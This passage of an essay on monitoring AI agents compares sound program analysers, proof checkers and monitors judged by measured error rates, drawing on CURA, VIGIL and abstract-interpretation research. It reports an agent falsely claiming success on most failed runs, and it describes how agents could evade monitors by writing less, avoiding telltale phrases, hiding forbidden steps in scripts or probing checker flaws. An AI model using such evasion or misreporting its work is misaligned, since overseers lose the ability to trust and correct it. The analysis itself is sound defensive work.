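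Even so, if proofs became easier to produce, the case for keeping the checker fixed while the provers improve would be stronger. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. An AI agent that writes a program could therefore also write the proof that the program is safe, and the monitor would not have to trust the agent. As BCF's 13 bugs show, this depends on the checker being correct. An agent that can try thousands of proofs may find a flaw in a checker that nobody has verified.

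The method applies most directly to the code that agents write. The kernel can construct P ∧ ¬C because each eBPF instruction has an exact mathematical meaning. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether an e-mail reveals personal information, and a better prover would not produce one. For such decisions, keeping up with the best available analyser still means replacing the monitor itself.

### Verdicts that people cannot predict

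Java programmers can work out a definite-assignment verdict by hand, but eBPF programmers often struggle to understand a verdict even after receiving it. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 235 rejections, explains that the error message gives the place where verification stopped, but the program may have lost the information needed for the proof much earlier. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers often have to modify a program repeatedly before it passes. They built a verification tool that lets programmers add explanatory annotations instead.

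Most of this difficulty would remain if the kernel developers froze the verifier, because it comes from the analyser's complexity and poor error messages. With a moving standard, a program may also pass on one version of the kernel and fail on another. An author whose program has to run on several versions must satisfy all of them, and so gains little from an improvement until the older versions go out of use.

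Numbered versions deal with part of the problem. Each version can give fixed verdicts, and an operator can run the next one in advance, as Rust users can with nightly builds. A regulator could also let operators stay on an old version for a limited time, unless it has a dangerous hole. The remaining uncertainty, which a frozen checker avoids, would be whether a five-year plan will still be permitted in its fourth year. Long-term investors already face that risk from changes in the law, but software can change much faster.

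Upgrades can also go wrong. Rust 1.100.0 accidentally stopped the compiler from recognising some valid code, and the developers reversed the change fifteen days later in version 1.100.1. An operator whose agent handles urgent work might not be able to wait that long, so a rule that follows new versions also needs a quick way to return to the previous one.

### Who decides when to upgrade

Whoever chooses the next version of the analyser changes what everyone else is allowed to do. In Rust, a team responsible for the type system makes the decision on Polonius Alpha after a public test period and a written report. Linux developers discuss changes to the verifier in public, and the kernel's records show who wrote, reviewed and accepted each one. Users who dislike a decision can examine the reasons for it and, if necessary, keep using an older version or modify the code themselves.

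If the company that sells an AI agent also controls its monitor, it could describe a looser monitor as a more precise one, since both raise fewer alarms. An established company might also favour a stricter version that its own agent already passes and a competitor's does not. A regulator could decide whether to adopt a new version instead, but it might lack the expertise to evaluate the version or take years to approve it.

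The evidence required for an upgrade should depend on the reason for it. Someone who wants to remove a false alarm should have to show that the new version still rejects everything dangerous that the old one rejected. Someone who wants to close a hole can show an example of harmful behaviour that the current version clears. People outside the company should be able to examine both kinds of evidence, and somebody without a stake in the result should make the decision. The power to close a dangerous hole quickly can be separate from the power to loosen the standard, and reviewers can check soon after each emergency change that the emergency was real.

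If the proof checker stays fixed, it matters less who controls upgrades, because anyone can build a better prover without permission. A small company whose agent gets a false alarm can look for a proof itself or pay someone else to, and the checker will apply the same test whoever supplies the proof. Someone still has authority over the specification, the checker and the program that turns an action into a statement to be proved. Those parts change less often than the provers do, so outsiders have more time to examine each change.

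## Fourth view: monitors should be judged by measured error rates instead of soundness

A proof can show that a program stays inside its memory, but nobody can write down a theorem that says an e-mail reveals no personal information. For rules like this, people who hold the fourth view accept that some clearances may be wrong. They run the monitor on cases with known answers and count its mistakes.

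Recall is the share of violations that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that raise one. A sound monitor never clears a violation, so its recall is 100%. An engineer who accepts 95% recall may get far fewer false alarms, and can also build monitors for rules that no analyser can express.

The published arguments against insisting on soundness come mostly from program analysis. Developers of the agent monitors described below also report error rates, but applying the argument to AI oversight in general goes further than they do.

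### Deliberately unsound analysers

*In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, says that every realistic whole-program analysis tool its writers know of makes some unsound choices on purpose. Tools usually make these choices because a few features of the programming language are hard to analyse soundly. In JavaScript, for example, `eval` runs text as code. The text may be available only when the program runs, so a sound analyser has to assume that the call could do anything. It can then determine almost nothing about the program's variables and raises alarms on much of the code that follows. It also slows down because it has many more possible behaviours to track.

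Designers therefore often have the analyser treat `eval` as if it did nothing, unless the analyser can work out in advance what text `eval` will run. This leaves a large gap, since nearly all big JavaScript programs use `eval` somewhere.

The manifesto calls such tools "soundy". A soundy analyser over-approximates the behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignores some behaviour of a few that experts know about. The manifesto asks researchers to publish a list of those features and measure what the analyser misses, for instance by comparing its results with what programs do when they run. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (2015) is an early attempt to measure this.

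Astrée is sound and reached zero false alarms, but its designers tuned it to a narrow class of control programs. Smaragdakis (2016) points out that an analysis that is sound for a restricted version of a language is typically not sound for the full language. An AI agent that writes and runs scripts is more like a JavaScript program full of `eval` than like flight-control software.

The manifesto argues that many uses of analysis can tolerate unsoundness, and lists code editors, bug finders and security tools. Security tools are a doubtful example, because an attacker can read the published list of omissions and put malicious code in those gaps, whereas a programmer who never thinks about the analyser will hit them only by chance.

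### Tools that report only real bugs

Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic, which he published in 2020 while working at Facebook, gives up reliable clearances and gets reliable bug reports in exchange. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, a set of lecture slides, compare it with Tony Hoare's older logic for proving programs correct. Let post(P) be the set of states a program can reach from the starting states P. In Hoare's logic, one proves that

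post(P) ⊆ Q,

so Q over-approximates what the program can do. In O'Hearn's logic, one proves that

Q ⊆ post(P),

so every state in Q is one the program really can reach. Such a Q is an under-approximation, and if it contains an error, the program has a bug.

Suppose the program that computes 10/x has a third, rare input that sets x to 0. A bug finder based on O'Hearn's logic can follow only that path and correctly report a division by zero. It can never report this error in the original program, where x is always −1 or 1. The interval analyser raises an alarm on both programs. But if the bug finder follows only the path where x is 1, it misses the error in the faulty program, so the absence of a report is not evidence that a program is safe.

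The slides credit O'Hearn with the observation that someone proving a program correct may forget details along each path but has to cover all the paths, while someone proving it incorrect has to keep the details but may forget some of the paths. Dropping paths saves a lot of computation, and a tool can also stop after two or three iterations of a loop instead of looking for a fixpoint.

Bruni and Gori describe a large company with more than 100,000 code changes a week, where the analysis tool should report errors within 15 minutes and should not "spam the developers". Programmers who have chased many false alarms start to ignore the real ones.

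A monitor of this kind would suit decisions about penalizing AI agents. On the first view, an accuser has to show that a violation occurred, and a report from an under-approximating tool shows this. But the logic puts no limit on how many violations the tool misses, so its users still have to measure that.

### Can any procedure certify an AI system?

Two papers from 2026 argue that sound certification of AI systems has mathematical limits. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure for deciding whether an AI system is aligned can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, which applies the sense of soundness used so far to a whole AI system. A complete procedure never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal uses "false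 positive" to mean a wrong clearance, whereas most papers on monitors use it to mean a false alarm.

One of Agarwal's two arguments concerns evidence. In a simple example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they behave differently only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9 sees the same outputs from both. Every other aligned system also gives these outputs, so a sound verifier has to reject them all. More queries can narrow the range of thresholds that the verifier can't tell apart, but they can't eliminate it.

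This argument assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs. A verifier that could read the system's parameters would see θ immediately. Static analysis does read them, and it can cover infinitely many inputs with a single interval. Agarwal also trained a small neural network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then ran a sound interval analysis on boxes of increasing size inside that region. The analysis certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. The network met its target at only 95% of a grid of test points, so some of the boxes that the analysis didn't certify may have contained real violations.

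Agarwal's other argument covers verifiers that can read the system, and it establishes the three-way conflict by itself. Deciding exactly whether a standard neural network satisfies a property is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, a verifier that is always right will take an impractical amount of time on some networks. For systems that can simulate any computer, Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, so the NP-hardness result applies to them but Rice's theorem does not.

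Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches a similar conflict with a different argument. An exhaustive search can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though it may take far too long. But no algorithm can check whether a property holds on every possible finite machine, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the statements that are true in every finite structure.

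Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its successor. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets two technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its safety status under Φ. The proof treats keeping that status as a property of what a program computes and applies Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita argues that appointing a second AI system as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to check a fully general system would have to be just as general and would need checking too.

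The best reply to both papers was published before either of them. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) answered a paper that had used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence. CSER points out that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about the particular programs they build. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write programs to be easy to verify, and can build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER grants that a complex system may remain very hard to predict in practice.

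The suggestion about subroutines holds up less well than the rest, because much of what agents now do is write and run new code. But a monitor can constrain an agent without predicting it. For example, a monitor can enforce "Send no message after reading a file" with one bit of memory, however strange the agent's reasoning is. The impossibility results concern certifying everything a system might do, which a monitor that checks each action as it comes does not need to do.

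The results also don't establish which property to give up. Agarwal classifies all current alignment evaluations, such as benchmarks and red-team tests, as methods that gave up soundness, and asks developers to state which property they relaxed and what their evidence leaves out. The argument for relaxing soundness therefore has to be that, for a requirement as broad as "aligned", any sound monitor people know how to build would refuse nearly everything.

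### Detecting failed runs with CURA

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer jobs. It fully solved 290 and failed 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs, so its own reports rarely revealed its failures.

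The monitor uses only records that the agent's software already produces. It looks at how much text the agent generates, phrases such as "going in circles", and how far the timing and the changes on screen depart from those of successful runs. At each step t it combines these signals into a score S<sub>t</sub>, which is higher when the run looks worse, and updates a running total:

W<sub>t</sub> = max(0, W<sub>t−1</sub> + S<sub>t</sub> − 0.5).

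The monitor raises an alarm when its running total reaches a threshold, which is 16.97 in one setting. If every step scores 2, the total grows by 1.5 a step and passes that threshold at the twelfth step. A step that scores 0 lowers the total by 0.5, though never below zero. One odd step is therefore not enough to cause an alarm.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate within a chosen budget. They measured the results on both the calibration runs and held-out successful runs.

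| False-alarm budget | Successful runs tested | Recall | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Calibration runs | 0.423 | 0.066 |
| 0.10 | Held-out runs | 0.41 | 0.056 |
| 0.20 | Calibration runs | 0.606 | 0.159 |
| 0.20 | Held-out runs | 0.56 | 0.140 |

Even with the larger budget, the monitor missed more than 40% of failures on the held-out test. It did better than an alarm based only on the amount of text generated, which had a recall of 0.34 and 0.38 at the two budgets. The monitor's recall also varied widely between tasks. At a budget of 0.10, it caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on media-player or document tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and confidently.

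These numbers would be useless for guarding a bank account, but they are good enough for deciding when to call in a stronger AI model. In one experiment, an alarm brought in such a model to correct the agent partway through a task. On reruns of 70 failed tasks, the alarm went off 38 times and this setup rescued 23 tasks, as many as when the stronger model planned all 70 from the start. A missed failure here leaves the operator no worse off than without the monitor. A false alarm brings in the expensive model up to twice in a run and may also do some harm. When Kumar and colleagues reran the 46 successful tasks on which the alarm had gone off, the agent solved only 38 again. Chance differences between runs may explain some of those losses, but an intervention could also spoil a run that was going well.

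### What a finite-sample guarantee promises

Kumar and colleagues call their alarms "certified". The certificate is a statement about probability. For a budget of 0.10, it is

Pr(false-alarm rate ≤ 0.10) ≥ 0.95.

The false-alarm rate in this formula is the unknown long-run rate on successful runs. The 95% refers to the random choice of calibration runs. If many teams each collected their own successful runs and followed the same procedure, at least 95% of them would get a threshold whose long-run rate is within the budget. The guarantee is called "finite-sample" because it holds for the actual number of runs collected, not only as that number grows towards infinity.

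Suppose a team has 100 successful runs for calibration, and a certain threshold raises alarms on 4 of them. If the true rate were 10%, the probability of 4 or fewer alarms would be about 2.4%, which is below 5%, so the threshold passes. With 5 alarms the probability would be about 5.8%, and the threshold would fail. The procedure starts from the highest threshold, which gives the fewest alarms, works downwards, and keeps the last one that passes before the first failure. This allowance for chance explains why CURA's actual rates were well below the budgets.

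The guarantee applies to successful runs from the same source as the calibration runs, meaning the same agent doing the same mix of tasks. It is easy to obtain because it needs no examples of failure, but for the same reason it puts no bound on how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms. The guarantee is close to the reverse of soundness, which allows no wrong clearances but any number of false alarms.

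### VIGIL's exact checks and inexact inputs

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can contain an exact checker and still need measured error rates. It is designed to enforce the written instructions that come with an agent's "skills", which are packages of guidance, scripts and tools. For example, an instruction may require the agent to validate a file before another step uses it. If the agent skips that check, it violates the instruction, though each step it does take can look harmless alone.

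VIGIL converts the agent's tool calls into a list of events with named inputs and outputs. A language model translates the written instructions into rules about those events, such as "a file must be validated before it is used". A solver checks whether the recorded events satisfy the rules. If they don't, the solver identifies the step at fault, which the agent's software can block.

The main test used 152 runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without. Li and colleagues had labeled candidate runs by hand. VIGIL caught 69 of the violations and raised 8 false alarms.

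| Monitor | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 | Recall | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| A language model reading the whole run | 48 | 5 | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| AgentSpec, which checks each action separately | 34 | 12 | 47.2% | 73.9% |
| Progent, which uses lists of permitted calls | 40 | 47 | 55.6% | 46.0% |

With only 72 violations, chance alone leaves the true recall anywhere between about 88% and 99%, even for new runs that closely resemble these.

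The errors came from the steps before the solver, so proving the solver correct would not have prevented them. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both actions happened inside the script, so neither appeared in the list of events. In one false alarm, the instructions restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model left out the word "bulk" and VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

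VIGIL is close to soundy in the manifesto's sense. It handles the events it records exactly, and Li and colleagues state openly that it does not observe what happens inside opaque scripts. They ran it on 216 executions of skills from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alarms, of which they confirmed 34, or 77%. Recall can't be calculated from these results because nobody knows how many violations VIGIL missed.

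### When harmful actions are rare

Nearly half the runs in VIGIL's main test contained a violation. Most real agents break rules much less often, so at the same error rates, a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the 99,990 harmless ones. The operator therefore receives about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are true.

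The same arithmetic applies to VIGIL. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same but only 1 run in 1,000 broke a rule, the share of its alarms that are true would fall from 90% to about 1%. Any safety claim that reports this share should also report how often runs broke a rule in the test.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000, for half the alarms in the example to be true. Certifying that rate with CURA's method would take more than 33,000 harmless examples, even if the monitor raised no alarm on any of them.

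Under the same assumptions, a clearance lowers the chance that a given action is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. On the fourth view, people may conclude from a clearance that the risk is about a tenth of what it was, though the action may still be harmful.

A sound monitor with the same false-alarm rate would still be better, giving 10 true alarms among about 1,010. The choice becomes hard when soundness requires more false alarms. Suppose the best sound monitor raises an alarm on 20% of harmless actions. Switching to it would catch the tenth harmful action but add about 19,000 false alarms. That would be absurd if the harm is a misplaced calendar entry. If the harm is the deletion of a hospital's records, the operator should probably accept the extra alarms, or else not let the agent take that kind of action at all.

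### Putting a limit on the probability of a violation

A monitor can also combine measured error rates with a proof. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) starts with estimates of how often individual tools fail and calculates an upper limit on the probability that the agent's next action breaks a rule.

In their example, an agent uses a tool to redact sensitive information from file A, merges the result with file B and tries to send the merged file to another company. A classifier puts the probability that A is sensitive at 0.9 and the probability that B is sensitive at 0.2. The tool fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if B is, or if A is and the redaction failed.

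If these events were independent, the calculation would be:

1. A is sensitive and the redaction fails: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
2. Either that happens or B is sensitive: 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the events may be connected. The tool might fail only on the kind of information in A, in which case the probability in the first step is 0.1. B might also never be sensitive when those failures occur, so nothing has to be subtracted in the second step. The worst case is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop the agent if it used the worst-case calculation, but would let it send the file if it used the earlier one.

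The difference can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file, and each run has a 0.1 probability of missing a name, assuming independence gives a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 probability that both runs miss it. If the second run always misses the same name as the first, the real probability is still 0.1.

Finding the exact worst case takes too long for large examples, since the number of combinations doubles with every added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that may overstate the worst case but never understates it, which is over-approximation applied to a probability. They call the method "sound", meaning that an action the monitor clears may still break the rule, but the risk of that is below the chosen limit as long as the input rates are right.

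The input rates come from testing, with an allowance for chance. For instance, a tool that never fails in 100 tests gets an upper limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot change the failure rates, which is a strong assumption for a classifier that reads text an attacker may have written.

Long tasks are another problem. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, so the monitor has to block the result. If the risks were independent, the chance would be 64%. Without some knowledge of how the risks are related, the monitor blocks too much, as an overcautious static analyser does.

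In tests on recorded command-line tasks with a 20% risk limit, the method blocked every case whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit and no others, taking about 0.2 seconds on average. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of those cases. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the tools' error rates at random and left out the more complicated tasks, so the tests show only that the method calculates risk accurately on small cases, not how many real leaks it would prevent.

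### Whose error rate is it?

A measured error rate depends on the monitor as well as on the agent it watches. This is clearest when the monitor reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that monitorability "depends on the monitor in question". They chose a human reader as their standard and had a language model score reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer.

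Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage on hard questions they answered correctly. Under this standard, a chain of thought in a language the user does not speak gets a low legibility score, although another AI system might read it easily. Emmons and colleagues expect their scores to be a lower bound on what monitors in general could do. They also say the scores apply to models behaving normally and cannot replace tests against models that try to hide their reasoning.

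This dependence on a monitor does not extend to the rule itself. To calculate recall, someone has to decide which actions were violations without using the monitor being tested. The fourth view therefore needs an outside standard, as the first view does, and has the same difficulty with vague rules. If two careful people disagree about what counts as personal information, a monitor's measured recall depends on which of them labelled the test cases.

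### When the agent changes

The strongest objection to relying on measured rates is that they describe past behaviour, and agents change. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model and left CURA's threshold alone, the false-alarm rate tripled. The new agent worked differently, and the certificate no longer applied to it, even though nobody had tried to fool the monitor.

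Measured recall is even less reliable when an agent tries to evade its monitor, because recall is an average over the violations in a test. If a monitor catches 90% of them and the agent learns which kinds make up the other 10%, the agent can commit only those kinds, and the monitor will catch none. Kumar and colleagues say that an agent could escape CURA by writing less, keeping its runs short and avoiding telltale phrases, and they recommend never training an agent against its monitor. VIGIL's blind spot would be even easier to exploit, since the agent would only have to put the forbidden steps inside a script.

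A sound monitor does not have this weakness as long as the assumptions behind its proof hold. The one-bit rule against sending messages after reading a file works equally well on last year's agent, this year's agent, and an agent trying to get around it.

Defenders of measured rates can answer that operators should test again after every update. This works well for false alarms, because harmless runs are plentiful. Recall is much harder to check in use. In the earlier example, the one harmful action the monitor missed is among about 99,000 it cleared, and someone who reviewed 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Operators therefore have to estimate recall from violations they stage themselves. Those tests can reveal that a monitor has got worse, but a good result covers only the kinds of violation the testers thought of.

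## Does a more precise analyser only remove false alarms?

Operators replace their monitors as well as their agents. Splitting intervals at zero removed the false alarm on 10/x. For some analysers, upgrades like this provably do no harm, because each new version clears everything the old one cleared, plus some acceptable programs that the old one refused. But many analysers in daily use sometimes raise an alarm with a richer domain on a program that they cleared with a cruder one. The four views disagree about what such a reversal means.

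### When a richer domain can only help

Domain B is at least as precise as domain A if B can describe exactly every set of values that A can. Split intervals are at least as precise as plain ones, since the interval [−5, 3] is also the pair [−5, −1] and [0, 3]. Let ρ<sub>A</sub>(X) be γ(α(X)) computed in A, which is the set of values that A's best description of X allows. Ranzato and Tapparo, in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, recall the standard result that B is at least as precise as A exactly when

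ρ<sub>B</sub>(X) ⊆ ρ<sub>A</sub>(X) for every set X.

In other words, describing a set in B never adds a value that describing it in A would leave out.

Let F(X) be the program's initial states together with every state it can reach in one step from X. Enlarging X never makes F(X) smaller. An analyser that uses domain A and the best abstract operations computes ρ<sub>A</sub>(F(X)) in each round. If it also finds the least fixpoint exactly, its result R<sub>A</sub> is the smallest set that a further round does not lead out of. R<sub>B</sub> is the corresponding result for B. The proof that B clears everything A clears has four steps:

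1. R<sub>A</sub> is a fixpoint, so ρ<sub>A</sub>(F(R<sub>A</sub>)) = R<sub>A</sub>.
2. B adds no more than A does, so ρ<sub>B</sub>(F(R<sub>A</sub>)) ⊆ ρ<sub>A</sub>(F(R<sub>A</sub>)) = R<sub>A</sub>.
3. A round of B's analysis that starts from R<sub>A</sub> therefore stays inside R<sub>A</sub>. R<sub>B</sub> is the smallest set with this property, so R<sub>B</sub> ⊆ R<sub>A</sub>.
4. If A clears the program, then R<sub>A</sub> ⊆ Spec. It follows that R<sub>B</sub> ⊆ Spec, so B clears the program too.

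The argument also works for an analyser that simplifies after every instruction instead of once a round, because each instruction preserves the inclusions.

The proof does not apply when neither domain is more precise than the other. If x is −1 or 1, parity analysis rules out division by zero in 10/x because x is odd, whereas the interval [−1, 1] includes zero and causes a false alarm. But if x is 2 or 4, the interval [2, 4] excludes zero, while "even" includes it. An operator who replaced intervals with parity would therefore remove the first false alarm and introduce the second.

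### Widening can reverse the result

Most analysers that use intervals rely on widening instead of computing the least fixpoint. Widening forces the rounds to stop by jumping to an infinite bound. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2023) shows how this can go wrong, using a program that keeps an index i into a circular array, starting at 0. On each pass through an endless loop, the program may add 1 to i, and it sets i back to 0 if i has gone above 42. The specification is that i stays below 1,000.

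The interval [0, 42] describes i exactly and would prove this. But the analyser computes [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and then widens to [0, +∞). Narrowing doesn't recover the bound, because on some passes the program doesn't change i, so every value in the widened interval remains. The analyser therefore raises a false alarm, even though its domain contains the interval it needs.

In Monniaux's slightly different version, the program's check that i is below 1,000 also discards larger values, so narrowing ends at [0, 999]. Monniaux says that this interval cannot prove the assertion, but another pass from [0, 999] stays below 1,000, so an analyser that tested the assertion again would succeed. The example works only if the check leaves the range of i unchanged.

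A vaguer starting condition can lead to a better result. Suppose we specify only that i starts between 0 and 42. The first pass gives [0, 42] again. The range has not grown, so the analyser clears the program without widening.

This happens because widening depends on the difference between two rounds. Widening [0, 1] with [0, 2] gives [0, +∞), because the upper bound has risen. Widening [0, 2] with [0, 2] gives [0, 2]. The first calculation starts from a smaller interval than the second but produces a larger one. The proof above assumed that smaller sets lead to smaller results, which is not always true with widening.

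A method that finds the least fixpoint avoids the problem. For the circular index, a pass leaves the interval [0, h] unchanged exactly when

h = max(h, min(h + 1, 42)).

The least solution is h = 42, and every larger h, including infinity, is also a solution. Widening skipped all the useful ones. Monniaux describes several ways to solve such equations automatically, and judges that policy iteration, which works through the possible choices for each maximum, works best for large programs. Exact methods do not exist for every domain, though. As of 2023, Monniaux knew of no algorithm that could always tell whether a proof exists in the domain of convex polyhedra, which describes variables by any number of linear inequalities. Monniaux has proved that no such algorithm exists if programs may contain quadratic tests.

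Monniaux's second example also uses polyhedra, which are at least as precise as intervals because an interval is two inequalities. The program has two variables, i and j, which both start at 0. On each pass through its loop, it either sets i to 0, or sets i to 1 and j to 0. If i is 0, it then adds 1 to j. So i is always 0 or 1, and j counts the passes since i was last 1.

Interval analysis finds that i lies in [0, 1] if it waits one round before widening or narrows once afterwards. After n rounds, the polyhedral analysis has a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, n). The sloping side moves in every round, so widening removes it and leaves only i ≥ 0 and j ≥ 0. The analysis loses the bound i ≤ 1 because that bound followed from the sloping side and was not itself a side of the triangle.

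If the program uses i to pick one of two items in a list, the interval analyser clears the program and the polyhedral one raises a false alarm. The variable j has no effect on i, but if the programmer deleted j, the polyhedral analyser would have only one variable to work with and would find the bound on i.

### When an extra fact causes an alarm

Reversals can occur even without loops. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and a program sets y to x and then z to x − y. The value of z is always 0, but an interval analyser computes [−1, 1] because it does not record that x and y are equal. Astrée records that y stands for x, substitutes x for y, simplifies x − x to 0, and keeps only the values that both calculations allow.

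Tracking more facts does not always help. For example, a program might set j to i + 1 and l to j + 1, then enter a branch only if j is greater than 0. Inside the branch, l is greater than 1, so the program can safely divide by it. An analyser that tracks only l = j + 1 uses the check on j to clear the division. An analyser that tracks both facts substitutes i + 1 for j and gets l = i + 2. It has no information about i, so it can't rule out that l is 0 and raises a false alarm.

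Monniaux reports that this effect caused false alarms on some industrial programs. A more advanced analyser could use the first fact in reverse, infer from j > 0 that i is greater than −1, and clear the program again, but this further upgrade may have unexpected effects too.

### How often a richer domain does worse

Arceri, Mastroeni and Zaffanella (2022), in *Decoupling the ascending and descending phases in Abstract Interpretation*, counted such reversals on 35 C programs with the analyser PAGAI. At each of 281 points where the analyser widens, they compared its results about the variables under two domains. Octagons, the domain of intermediate precision, can bound the sum or difference of two variables, as in x + y ≤ 10.

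| Domains compared | Same result | Richer domain better | Simpler domain better | Each found something the other missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals and octagons | 66.5% | 32.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Intervals and polyhedra | 53.7% | 37.0% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Octagons and polyhedra | 69.4% | 21.4% | 6.8% | 2.5% |

Polyhedra were clearly better than intervals overall. But at 9.3% of the points, or about 26 of the 281, the polyhedra analysis missed something that the interval analysis had found. Arceri and colleagues attribute this to widening and to the different approximations that domains may use for the same instruction, for example when a test is not linear. The figures describe the facts the analyser inferred about loops, which may or may not change a verdict. The researchers had also switched off PAGAI's more sophisticated techniques.

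Their own method avoids most of these losses. The analyser widens in the simpler domain, then moves its result into the richer domain for narrowing. If both domains narrow from that result by the same fixed number of plain rounds, the richer one is provably at least as precise. With intervals first and polyhedra second, the result was better than with intervals alone at 23.1% of the points and worse at 0.4%, a single point. To avoid the losses, the method gives up some of the benefit of using polyhedra throughout.

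In *Analyzing the Analyzers*, Zheng and Yao (2026) took 2,006 logical formulas produced by two program analysers and computed the best description of each in four domains. They then measured what share of the states allowed by each description actually satisfied the formula. The share averaged 76.1% for intervals, 76.6% for zones (which bound differences between variables) and 77.2% for octagons, which took about 12 times as long as intervals.

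Because Zheng and Yao used only best descriptions and no widening, octagons could not do worse than intervals, and the scores show only a small gain. They had to drop about a third of their original formulas because the counting took too long, so the gap may differ for harder formulas. The score also weights all impossible states equally, but a verdict may depend on a single one, such as the zero in [−1, 1].

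The best score, 85.7%, went to a domain that records which bits of a number are known, much like the one in the eBPF verifier. But it isn't a refinement of intervals, because on average 3.5% of the impossible states it allowed were ones that intervals had excluded. A regulator who picked an analyser by its average score could therefore still withdraw some clearances.

Some programs gain nothing from a richer domain. The monotone programs that Campion and colleagues studied, which preserve or reverse the order of their inputs, already have a fully precise analysis in intervals. One example is ReLU, a neural network function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others alone. Its outputs are never negative, so if the best interval for them includes 0, one of the real outputs is 0. An alarm about dividing by ReLU's output is therefore never false if it is based on that interval. The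 theorem guarantees that a precise analysis exists, but an analyser that widens may still miss it. "Monotone" here describes the program, and doesn't mean that the analyser's verdicts improve steadily from one version to the next.

### Putting a number on the imprecision

Full precision is rare, so researchers have looked for a weaker guarantee. An analysis is partially complete with bound ε if its result is always within ε of the best description of the real result. The designer chooses how to measure distance, for instance by counting the extra whole numbers in an interval. In the earlier absolute-value example, the analyser computed [0, 7] instead of [7, 7], which adds seven numbers, so the result meets a bound of 7 but not 6. A bound of 0 means that the analyser loses only what its domain cannot express.

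A bound of this kind would limit which verdicts an upgrade can reverse. Suppose a temperature setting must stay below 100, and the old and new analysers each overestimate its maximum by at most 10. If the real setting never goes above 85, each analyser computes a maximum of at most 95, so both clear the program. Only programs that come within 10 of the limit can get different verdicts. This works for limits on a range, but it does not help with 10/x, where the forbidden value, zero, lies between two values that x can really take.

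*Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) shows how to obtain such bounds from the program itself. The method requires the distance between properties of two outputs to be at most k times the distance between properties of the corresponding inputs. If k is 2 and describing an input in the abstract domain moves it by at most 3, the best analysis in that domain is off by at most 6. The paper provides rules for proving the condition one instruction at a time. These rules need side conditions because two programs that each satisfy the condition may not satisfy it when run in sequence.

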